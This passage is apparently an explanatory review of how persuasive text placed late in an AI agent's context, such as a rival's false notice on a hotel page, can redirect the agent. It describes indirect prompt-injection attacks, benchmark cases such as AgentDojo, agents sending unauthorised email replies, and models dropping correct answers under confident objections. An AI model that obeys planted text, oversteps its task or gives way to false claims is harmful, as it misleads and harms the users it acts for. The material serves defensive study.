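# Redirecting AI agents with persuasive text placed late in their context

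## What is late-context persuasion, and how does it reach an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a booking form, and reading what the tools return. Its context is all the text the model receives as input when it produces its next output. Some of that text comes from strangers, who may want the agent to do something its user never asked for. They might achieve this through "late-context persuasion", in which the agent reads a confident claim or instruction after it has already read most of its evidence or settled on a choice, and changes what it does as a result.

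"Late-context persuasion" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. Researchers have mostly studied its parts separately, in work on how well models use information at different places in a long text, on sycophancy (a model's tendency to give way when somebody disagrees with it), and on indirect prompt injection (an attack that plants instructions in content an agent will read).

### The agent loop

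Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room in Lisbon. The agent's language model only produces text, so an ordinary program runs the tools and assembles the model's input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a booking agent can work in much the same way. The program puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

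In the hotel task, the agent's first tool call searches for rooms and returns a list. The second opens one hotel's booking terms, which allow free cancellation up to two days before arrival. The third opens a page of notices and guest comments about the same hotel. When the model then decides whether to book, its context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions, the user's request, the list, the terms and finally the notices, with the model's tool calls in between. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's context in the same way, as the instructions, tools and request followed by alternating actions and observations.

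Codex adds new text at the end of the prompt to save computation. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse computation from the last call. Bolin notes that the work of running the model then grows linearly with the conversation's length rather than quadratically. Editing anything near the top would lose that saving, so where possible Codex reports even a change of settings by adding a message at the end.

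The newest tool output therefore usually sits last. One exception is when the user sends a follow-up message, which goes after it, and some defended agents also repeat the user's request after the tool output. Long tasks bring another exception, because Codex replaces a conversation that passes a certain length with a shorter list of items. The hotel's booking terms might then remain only in condensed form, while a notices page that the agent opens afterwards appears in full. Agents do reach such lengths. Bolin mentions the possibility of hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses test tasks that take 15.56 steps on average.

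### One sequence of text, many authors

Programs label the parts of a context. In the OpenAI interface that Codex uses, each item of the initial prompt has a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a matching "chain of command" for deciding which instructions should apply when those from different sources conflict. Tool output has its own label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this label as marking outside content that the model should take into account but never obey.

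But the labels are only more text in the same sequence, and nothing in the model's construction enforces them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A database engine can receive a command and data through separate slots, in which case it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such slots and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Training can make it favour some parts of that text over others, but can't guarantee that it always will.

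Ye and colleagues measured how weak the boundary can be. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening. The model's written reasoning scored 85% on the probe for reasoning with correct labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The score depended mainly on how the passage was worded, and the label had little effect. These figures come from one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others.

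Better labels would solve only part of the hotel agent's problem. The model can learn from a tool label that the notices page came from outside, but not whether the hotel's manager wrote the notice.

Security researchers first worried about people who typed hostile instructions straight into a chatbot. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for this problem in September 2022. Five months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker leaves text where the victim's system is likely to fetch it, without accessing the system directly. They argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once a model retrieves outside material. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion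 tools, and real incidents have followed.

### The same notice, false and true

The last page the hotel agent reads contains a confidently worded notice that the refund policy has changed and new bookings are no longer refundable.

In one version, this claim is false, and the owner of a rival hotel posted it among the guest comments. The agent drops its first choice and books the rival, perhaps at a higher price. The user still gets a refundable room and may never notice anything wrong.

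In the other version, the notice is true. The hotel changed its terms that morning, and the terms page the agent read earlier was out of date. An agent that disregards the notice books a room the user cannot cancel, which is the one thing the user wanted to avoid. This notice is a legitimate update, meaning late information that is true and should change what the agent does.

The true and false notices can have the same wording, position and label, so the agent has to look elsewhere to tell them apart, by reloading the booking terms or asking the user. It can't rely on a fixed rule, because ignoring all late text would make it miss the true notice, and always following the latest text would make it act on the false one.

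*ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads while it works. Booking a refundable room is one example, as is most of what people would want an agent to do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found that existing tests mostly lack such tasks. If the user's request already specifies every action, an agent can ignore what it reads and still pass, so a defence that suppresses outside text looks better than it is. Dhouib and colleagues showed this suppression by asking a model to change a password from start to finish. The original model fetched the verification code through its tools and completed the change. After training to resist planted instructions, the model stopped and asked the user for the code instead of fetching it.

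### "Do this" and "this is so"

A planted instruction is a command to the agent, such as to book a different hotel, while a planted counterclaim only contradicts something the agent has read or concluded. The rival's notice is a counterclaim. It redirects the agent without a command because the agent is already trying to get the user a refundable room.

A command is easier to detect than a counterclaim. A hotel page normally has no reason to give orders to a booking agent, so a command there is suspicious in itself, although Dhouib and colleagues point out that a tool output may legitimately tell the agent to enter a code from the user's inbox. A counterclaim has the same form as the statements about the hotel that the agent opened the page to read.

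Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should comply depends on whether the approval is real. They argue informally that no fixed policy can always decide such cases correctly, because an attacker can always supply a false statement that would make the action proper if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such statements also blocks the true ones. The argument assumes that the agent cannot check the statement when it decides. A booking agent that can reload the hotel's terms is in a better position than an email assistant that cannot reach the department head.

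They also ran an experiment with 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had some authority to act. Two widely used injection detectors could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The detectors saw only the email, but whether the assistant had permission depended on what the user had told it, which makes the low scores less surprising. The claim had a modest effect on behaviour. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it, so most of the unauthorised replies reflected the model's tendency to overstep its task even without the claim. The experiment is good evidence that false claims are hard to detect, but it only weakly supports the idea that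 they have a large effect on behaviour.

Some defences now treat the two kinds of text separately. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a filter that rewrites tool output by fixed rules before the model reads it. The filter removes text that addresses the agent about its task, and a separate rule removes any claim that a payee's account has changed. This separate rule covers one well-known fraud and would not remove a notice about refunds. Because the filter only follows fixed rules, it presumably also removes a payee's honest notice of a new account.

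### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent does what the planted text is meant to make it do. The conditional attack success rate counts only the runs in which the agent read the text. If the attack succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, but the agent opened the page with the planted text in only 60, the attack success rate is 30% and the conditional rate is 50%. The difference matters for late text because an agent that finishes early never reaches it. For example, a hotel agent that books right after reading the terms never sees a notice on the next page, so that run doesn't show whether it would have resisted the notice.

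Many of the published rates come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024) with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Each security case pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user may want the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while the attacker plants text in the data to make the agent reserve the most expensive one in Paris. Fixed checking functions then inspect the simulated accounts and bookings to see which of the two happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations of task and attack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic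 Environments* (2026).

A low attack success rate can be misleading, because an agent that stops calling tools also stops carrying out attacks, so careful studies also report how often the agent finishes the user's task. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, Google's open model Gemma, with no added defence, carried out the attacker's goal in 39.5% of the AgentDojo runs that included an attack and completed the user's task in 64.0% of them.

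AgentDojo writes its attacker goals as instructions, so its scores are weak evidence about counterclaims. Debenedetti and colleagues also described a case similar to the hotel example, in which a user asks for a recommendation and text planted in one listing makes the model always pick that listing. They expected this attack to get past even defences that isolate the agent's planning from outside text, because it changes only the content of one tool result, not the plan.

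### Three meanings of "late"

"Late" can mean near the end of one document, as when the notice is at the bottom of its page, below the guest comments. It can also mean near the end of the whole context, with little or no other text between the notice and the model's next output. Or it can mean late in the task, after the agent has done most of the searching and comparing.

Text can be late in its document, in the task or in the context, and these positions can easily differ. A notice at the bottom of the first page an agent reads is late in its document but early in the task. It is also late in the context, but only for the agent's next decision, because a tool output is normally last when it arrives and each further call adds more text after it. A text's position in the context therefore has to be stated for a particular decision, whereas its position in the task is the step at which the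 agent first read it. Researchers speak of a recency effect when text near the end of the context has more influence, and of a primacy effect when text near the beginning does.

The evidence differs between the three meanings, and one study found opposite results for two of them. Mou and colleagues varied the step at which an agent first met planted instructions and, separately, the field of a tool's response that held them. Attacks succeeded more often at earlier steps and in later fields. Both comparisons used a single style of attack, and neither shows why position mattered. Earlier instructions might work better because the agent has more steps left in which to act on them, but the experiment did not isolate this.

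Whether an agent follows an instruction can also depend on the kind of source that contains it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) vary the source of a planted instruction separately from its position at the start, middle or end of that source. They find that an agent may follow an instruction in a project's documentation file but ignore the same words in a data file. The hotel notice is the last thing the agent reads, but it also looks like an official announcement, so either could be the reason if the agent changes its booking.

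## Do language models give more weight to what they read last?

It depends on the task. Models are often better at finding a single fact in a long text when it is near the end, especially if the text nearly fills the context window (the longest input the model accepts). But when two passages contradict each other and the model must choose between them, it usually picks the one that comes first. The hotel agent faces both tasks, because it has to find the refund notice and then choose it over the booking terms.

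Most of the experiments behind these findings put the same passages into one prompt and change only their order, so they test the effect of a passage's position in the context, not its position in the task.

### Finding one fact in a long text

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, followed by a question. Only one passage contained the answer. A search system had picked the others because they resembled the question. The 2,655 questions came from real Google searches. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list and counted how often the model's output contained a correct answer.

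When given 20 passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 75.8% of the time if the answer was in the first passage, 53.8% if it was in the tenth and 63.2% if it was in the last. Accuracy forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against the answer's position. The model scored 56.1% with no passages, which is higher than its score when the answer was in the tenth.

The relative heights of the U's two ends varied by model. GPT-3.5-Turbo did 12.6 points better with the first passage than the last, and LongChat-13B also did much better with the first, while MPT-30B-Instruct did slightly better with the last. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 did about equally well at both ends, at 59.9% and 60.1%, with a dip of only about four points between them. Size also seemed to matter, since Meta's Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters had the U shape, but the 7-billion version favoured only the end.

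A few months later, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias in Long Context Language Models*, reported a clearer preference for late text. They wrote short biographies of fictional people, so that no model could answer from memory, and hid the relevant one among up to about 180 others. Late documents had an advantage across models and context lengths, while the advantage of early documents was less general and shrank as the context grew. The open models they tested were all derived from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Liu and colleagues had found no early advantage at that size, so model size may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

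Peysakhovich and Lerer also looked at attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each part of its input while it computes the next word. Documents near the end got more weight, but at any given position, the relevant document got much more than an irrelevant one.

Later tests on longer texts gave mixed results. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with the most recent text. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start, which is hard to reconcile with a U-shaped curve, where performance is lowest in the middle.

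Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that researchers disagreed because they had filled different shares of the window. A text of 6,000 tokens fills three quarters of an 8,000-token window but less than 5% of a 128,000-token one. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and filled each window to between 6% and 100%. The relevant text gave the facts of a small puzzle, for example that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. They placed it at the start, in the middle or at the end of a mass of irrelevant text. They measured primacy as accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle.

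When input length was measured as a share of the context window, the models showed the same pattern. Until the input filled about half of the window, accuracy was higher for text at the start and end than for text in the middle. Past that point, accuracy stayed high for text at the end but fell to the level of the middle or below for text at the start, so the advantage of late text came mainly from the drop at the start. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on puzzles at the end, then in the middle, then at the start.

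An agent with a million-token window that has read 50,000 tokens has used 5% of it. If the pattern carries over, the first pages it read should still have an advantage. But it may not carry over, because Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U might come from training, in which models see mostly short texts. In that case, the effect would depend on the text lengths common in a model's training, and the advertised window is only a rough guide to those.

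Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, use a measure called the recency gap, which is a model's average recall for facts in the last quarter of the context minus its average recall for facts in the first quarter. A positive gap means the model recalls late facts better. Their measurements so far come from a pilot with four models of about a million parameters each, small enough to train on a laptop. They have not yet measured anything at a million tokens, but they fixed in advance how they will test Kimi K3, which has a window of that size, and what result would count as reading the context evenly (a gap within 5 points of zero).

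The pilot models were trained on sequences of 96 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 768. The standard design recalled early facts better at 96 tokens (a recency gap of −10.9 points) and late facts better at 768 (+15.2). This is the same direction as in the two studies of larger models, but the evidence is weak. The gap at 96 tokens had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across training runs, which is larger than the gap itself. Recall at 768 tokens was 26.3%, barely above the 25% a model could score by returning any value it had seen. In a second model, with an added gate on its attention, the gap went from −15.9 to +0.2. The other two models never learned the task.

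Recall tests differ from an agent's work in where the question is placed. Liu and colleagues put it after the passages, whereas an agent usually gets its request first and then reads. When they put the question both before and after the material, several models became almost perfect at looking up random codes in a list. The results with Wikipedia passages hardly changed, so a model that knows in advance what to look for can still miss it in the middle of the text.

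### Where position effects come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of the lists of the tokens it can see. The model first computes a relevance score for each visible token, and then turns the scores into weights:

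weight of token j = e^(score of j) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens)

Attention weights add up to one, so a token can only gain weight if others lose it. The model predicts the next word from the last token's list of numbers in the final layer. How much an earlier token affects the prediction therefore depends on how much of its information has reached that list, directly or through other tokens.

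Attention by itself ignores token order, so designers add a scheme that encodes each token's position. One such scheme, ALiBi, lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. When a token at position i attends to an earlier token at position j, ALiBi subtracts m × (i − j) from the score, where m is a fixed slope. MPT-30B-Instruct, one of the models in *Lost in the Middle*, uses ALiBi.

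With a slope of 0.001, a token 10 tokens back loses 0.01 from its score, and an equally relevant token 1,000 tokens back loses 1. The sum in the formula is the same for both and cancels out, so the nearer token gets e^0.99, or about 2.7, times the weight of the distant one. The distant token would get equal weight if its relevance score were 0.99 higher. If it were 10,000 tokens back, the ratio would be about 22,000 to 1, and its relevance score would need to be 9.99 higher. These numbers illustrate one scheme, with a slope chosen for easy arithmetic, and do not describe any particular model.

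Many open models, including the Llama family, instead use rotary encoding (RoPE). It rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are. RoPE contains no explicit penalty for distance, but Peysakhovich and Lerer note that it tends to reduce attention at long distances. They also attribute recency bias to the training data. In books, web pages and code, the best clues to the next word are mostly in the words just before it, so a model learns to attend to those words.

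The causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, has the opposite effect and favours early text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In the first layer, a token averages lists of numbers that each represent a single word. From the second layer on, each list already mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the first token is part of every mixture.

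For example, suppose a sequence has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's list is an equal mix of all three original lists, and half of the second token's list comes from the first token. The second layer averages these new lists in the same way, so the first token's share of the third token's list rises from 1/3 to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61%. After three layers it is 79%. Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of such attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about. A distance penalty slows this down. If each token can attend to only a fixed number of preceding tokens, the share still approaches 100%, but over more layers.

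Real models have dozens of layers but do not end up reading only their first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to residual connections. Each layer adds the new average to a token's existing list instead of replacing the list, so each token keeps part of its own content from layer to layer, and the last token keeps the most recent content. The table adds residual connections to the three-token example by letting every token keep half of its old list in each layer.

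| Share of each token in the last token's list | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 2 layers | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Attention only, 3 layers | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Half kept at each layer, 2 layers | 31.9% | 23.6% | 44.4% |
| Half kept at each layer, 3 layers | 45.3% | 25.1% | 29.6% |

When each layer keeps half, the middle token has the smallest share in both cases, so even this toy network has a U-shaped curve. Which end is higher depends on the number of layers and on how much each layer keeps.

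Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated how much of its input each layer keeps in real models, and used this to predict the influence of every position. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the predictions differed from measured influence by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. The predicted curves were broad and often U-shaped, though the researchers do not claim that every transformer must have a U-shaped curve. Because the theory averages over many texts and ignores their content, it can explain a general bias towards certain positions, but not which of two hotel pages will influence a model more.

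Measurements in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* seem to contradict all this. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) studied four models as they predicted the next word from the previous ten. Recency bias grew from layer to layer, and primacy bias was slight and faded, whereas the causal-mask theory predicts that early tokens gain influence with depth. The pattern was almost identical when they scrambled the words, so it did not depend on meaning.

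However, the two results concern different quantities. Rahimi and colleagues measured how much the prediction depends on each token position at a given layer, while the theorists traced the influence of the original words. By the last layer, all the information used for the prediction has to be in the final position, because the model reads its prediction from there, but that information may have come from much earlier words.

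Models can also attend to the start of a text for reasons unrelated to its content. They often put a large share of their attention on the first token, typically a meaningless marker, because the weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. Rizwan and colleagues trained the same small network in two ways. It put 31.6% of its attention on the first token when trained to predict every token, and 4.9% when trained to give only the final answer. Recall was about the same in both cases, so a plot of attention weights is poor evidence of which passages a model uses.

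### When two documents contradict each other

In the recall tests, only one passage was relevant to the question, whereas the hotel agent has two relevant pages that disagree. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested a simple version of this situation with 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web document that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. On whether vaping is harmful, for instance, one document warns of serious lung disease and the other says that vaping does no harm. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions with no document, with either document alone, and with both documents in each order.

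| What the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No document | 82.4% |
| Correct document only | 91.6% |
| False document only | 42.5% |
| Correct document, then false | 82.5% |
| False document, then correct | 71.4% |

All six models did better when the correct document came first. Adding the false document after the correct one lowered scores by 9.1 points compared with the correct document alone, enough to erase the correct document's entire benefit. Adding the false document before the correct one lowered scores by 20.2 points.

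Average accuracy understates the effect of order. When Han and colleagues swapped the documents, between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers changed. Qwen3.5-9B, the most recent of the six models, lost only 2.1 points of accuracy, so many of its changes must have cancelled out, because it used the first document on some questions and the last on others. At the other extreme, Microsoft's Phi-4 lost 19.4 points. The models' confidence was also less reliable when the false document came first. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was then 16.8 points, compared with 8.4 when the correct document came first.

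These were small models that had to answer yes or no with their next token, so they could not reason about the sources or look for a third one, as an agent could. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,781 sets of conflicting evidence and gave them to seven models, including larger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They concluded that models give more weight to earlier evidence.

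The support for this conclusion comes mostly from summaries. In about half of the cases there was no single right answer, and the model had to write a balanced summary of, say, opposing views on longer school days. Yang and colleagues measured how much each piece of evidence contributed by adding it to every combination of the other pieces and averaging how much more probable the model's summary became. This method is known as Shapley attribution.

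For Llama-3.1-8B, the first piece of evidence accounted for 69.0% of the total when the pieces were about different people or things with the same name, compared with roughly 34% if all pieces had equal shares. It accounted for 38.4% when the pieces differed in level of detail (equal share roughly 19%) and 35.0% when they differed in viewpoint (equal share roughly 22%). The first piece had the largest share in all seven models, and it kept its lead when the evidence was put in random order.

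A summary may lean on its first source because the model gives more room to whatever it takes up first, not because it has decided that the source is right. For questions with a correct answer, Yang and colleagues reported accuracy but did not break it down by the position of the true evidence. They found that, at every layer, Llama's internal state after reading all the evidence was closer to its state after reading the first piece alone than to its state after reading any other piece alone. When they shifted that state towards an even mix, Llama's accuracy on questions about dated claims rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. This fits the idea that favouring early evidence causes errors, although the shift may have helped in other ways.

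Those questions also show that the last text in a context may not contain the most recent information. In one, the model must say which university a researcher attended in 2030, given one text about his student days in the early 2000s and another, dated 2038, about his fourteen years at a different university. The dates determine the right answer, whichever text comes first. GPT-5 got 68.0% of such questions right, the best result of the seven. The hotel agent also needs to compare dates, since it should accept the notice if the hotel issued it after the terms page, whichever page the agent opened first.

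Models might also favour early documents because search results usually come in order of relevance, so the first document is often the best. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that models drew more on the first documents when the documents were in ranked order and the prompt mentioned the ranking. When the researchers shuffled the documents, the models drew on all positions about equally. The models may have favoured the early documents in the ranked list because they were more relevant, or because the prompt mentioned the ranking. Either way, researchers who keep documents in search order cannot tell a preference for early text from a preference for relevant text. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by showing every pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues had also checked for it by telling the models that the order was random, and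 found that the U-shaped curve remained, though its left end was slightly lower.

### Real search results

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that systems that answer questions from search results gain almost nothing from arranging those results well, even if order can change a quarter of a model's answers. They tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of fetching passages and putting them in the prompt, with four open models on three sets of factual questions.

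They began with a controlled test like the one in *Lost in the Middle*. With one relevant passage among four harmless ones, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 80.8% when the relevant passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last, just before the question. Across their controlled tests, position changed scores by up to about 5 points.

Then they did the same with a distracting passage, one that looks relevant but does not contain the answer. To measure the distraction, they told the model to decline if it could not find an answer and recorded the probability that it answered anyway. This was 28 to 34% with the distracting passage in the middle and 36 to 44% with it at the beginning or end, where passages containing the answer had also been more effective.

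With real search results, moving the top results to the positions a model weights most heavily promotes both relevant and distracting passages, and the two effects offset each other. Good search systems rank relevant passages near the top, but they rank the most distracting ones there too. More than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten. Cuconasu and colleagues compared search order, reverse order, random order and two orders tailored to the model's position bias. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%. No order was significantly better than random order with any model or search system.

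This result concerns average accuracy over many questions, so it does not conflict with the health questions. Changing the order can alter individual answers in both directions and leave the average unchanged. Whether the effects offset each other also depends on relevant and misleading passages being mixed together at the top. The hotel agent's two pages are not mixed, because the terms always come before the notice.

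### Why recall and choice can differ

The same model can favour late text in one respect and early text in another. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one task, the models had to pick the sentence that belonged in a gap. They made the most mistakes on gaps early in the report and fewer towards the end, as one would expect if they used recent text better. Yet when they were unsure, they tended to choose the options listed first, such as A or B. Answer options are not evidence, so choosing between them is only loosely comparable to weighing two conflicting documents.

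A model has to recall a page before it can act on it, and if it recalls two pages that disagree, it also has to choose between them. Veseli and colleagues have evidence that position mainly affects recall. They paired each of their puzzles with a plain question about a fact stated in it. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82% of the puzzles whose plain question it answered correctly and 38% of the others. Among the puzzles where a model had found the fact, accuracy depended much less on position, and for some models hardly at all. The puzzles contained no contradictions, so these results don't show how position affects the choice between conflicting pages.

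The two steps can produce opposite results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that when a model uses both hotel pages, it follows the first one 60% of the time. In a short context it always uses both, so it follows the booking terms in 60% of runs and the notice in 40%. In a long context, suppose it uses the early terms in only 60% of runs but the late notice in 95%, independently. It then follows the notice in about 61% of runs and the terms in 37%, and uses neither page in the rest. The model still favors the first page when it uses both, but it follows the notice more often overall because in 38% of runs the notice is the only page it uses.

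The causal mask may explain the preference itself. It lets the model use the first document when processing the second, but not the second when processing the first. Only the second document's internal representation can therefore include the fact that the two contradict each other. This explanation would fit the lean that Yang and colleagues found in Llama's internal state, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

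Context length may explain much of the difference between recall and choice. The health questions came with two documents, and the sets of conflicting evidence had between two and six pieces on average, so both probably filled only a small part of the models' windows. Veseli and colleagues found that early text had its strongest effect under those conditions, even for plain recall. Late text had its clearest advantages in contexts that were long for the model being tested. None of these researchers placed two contradictory documents far apart in a nearly full window, where a model's preference for the first document would be offset by its tendency to lose track of it.

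## Do models drop a correct answer when a confident objection comes last?

Many models do, but the rate varies from almost never to almost always, depending on the model and the wording of the objection. The objection's position at the end is probably only part of the reason models drop the answer. Who objects and whether the model has already given an answer also matter.

In the tests of conflicting documents, models read all the evidence before answering. In most of the tests below, the model answers first and then sees an objection, much as the hotel agent chooses a room based on the booking terms and then opens the notice. The objection usually comes from the user, whom a model has more reason to trust than a web page, so models may drop correct answers at a different rate when the objection is planted text.

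### One argument in two settings

Models often give way when a user disagrees with them, yet developers also rely on models to judge which of two answers is better. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a model treats the same argument differently in these two settings. They used three sizes of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and three Llama models. The models answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five sets, one each on common sense, logic and medicine and two on a wide range of academic subjects. Each model reasoned in writing before picking an answer.

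For each model, Kim and Khashabi then found questions on which another model had disagreed with it, and used the other model's written reasoning as the objection. If the tested model was wrong, they chose another model that was right. The tested model was right in about half of the resulting pairs, and each model had between 66 and 119 pairs per question set on average.

The model met the objection in one of two ways. In the follow-up setting, the user sent the challenger's reasoning as the next message and asked for a final answer. In the side-by-side setting, a single prompt contained the question and both answers, and the model had to decide which was correct. The main measure was the adoption rate, which Kim and Khashabi also split by whether the model had been right at first:

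adoption rate = share of all pairs in which the final answer is the challenger's

adoption when right = the same share, counting only pairs in which the model's first answer was right

adoption when wrong = the same share, counting only pairs in which the model's first answer was wrong

Adopting a challenger's answer is harmful when the model's original answer was right, because anyone who contradicts a right answer is wrong. When the original answer was wrong, switching is a correction here, because the challengers in those cases were always right.

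| Model | Adoption when right, follow-up | Adoption when right, side by side | Adoption when wrong, follow-up | Adoption when wrong, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
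| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |

Seven of the eight models dropped more right answers in the follow-up setting, and the Llama models dropped nearly twice as many. GPT-4o mini dropped fewer, and the difference for DeepSeek V3 was small enough to be chance. The samples were modest. GPT-4.1 started with about 164 right answers and dropped roughly 39 of them in the follow-up setting and 22 in the other.

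These results do not isolate the effect of position. In the follow-up, the model defends its own answer against a user, whereas in the side-by-side prompt it judges two unattributed answers and is instructed to analyse both. Kim and Khashabi do not report swapping the order of the two answers in the side-by-side prompt. If the model's own answer always came first, the objection came last in both settings, so its position cannot explain the difference between them.

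### Blunt assertions and full arguments

Kim and Khashabi also varied the wording of the follow-up. Three formal versions contained the challenger's full reasoning, the same reasoning with half its sentences missing, or only its answer. Three others were casual, like remarks a user might type. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Objection | Adoption rate | When right | When wrong |
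|---|---|---|---|
| Casual: flat assertion of the other answer | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Casual: asks if the model is sure and names the other answer | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual: disputes one point in the model's reasoning | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| Formal: full argument | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal: half of the argument | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal: answer without reasons | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |

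Among the formal objections, models adopted the objection's answer more often when it came with more reasoning. But a flat assertion with no reasons swayed them more often than the full argument did. Even GPT-4.1, the most resistant model, dropped 46.6% of its correct answers in response to the flat assertion.

The difference between 84.5% and 24.1% combines the effect of blunt wording with the effect of a reminder, so it does not establish that confidence persuades models better than reasons do. The formal prompts told the model to weigh the objection together with its own earlier analysis, and the casual ones did not. The formal prompt without reasons even asked the model to assess "the following reasoning" but supplied only a letter. A model may also take a user's flat statement of the answer as a correction from somebody who has the answer key.

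The quality of the arguments also had some influence. Kim and Khashabi had another model score both arguments in 319 of the pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the objection scored 0.89 points higher than the tested model's own argument when the model gave way, and 2.58 points lower when it held firm. But the differences varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of about 7 points, so models often chose the lower-scoring argument.

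### When a model should give way

A model must change some answers to correct its mistakes, but a useful one changes wrong answers more often than right ones. All eight models did so with every wording. The gap between the rates at which they changed wrong and right answers averaged about 25 percentage points for side-by-side presentation, 21 for the full argument and 17 for the flat assertion. The flat assertion changed the most answers but had the smallest gap.

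Whether giving way improves accuracy also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If that share is p, and every answer meets an objection, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × adoption when wrong − p × adoption when right

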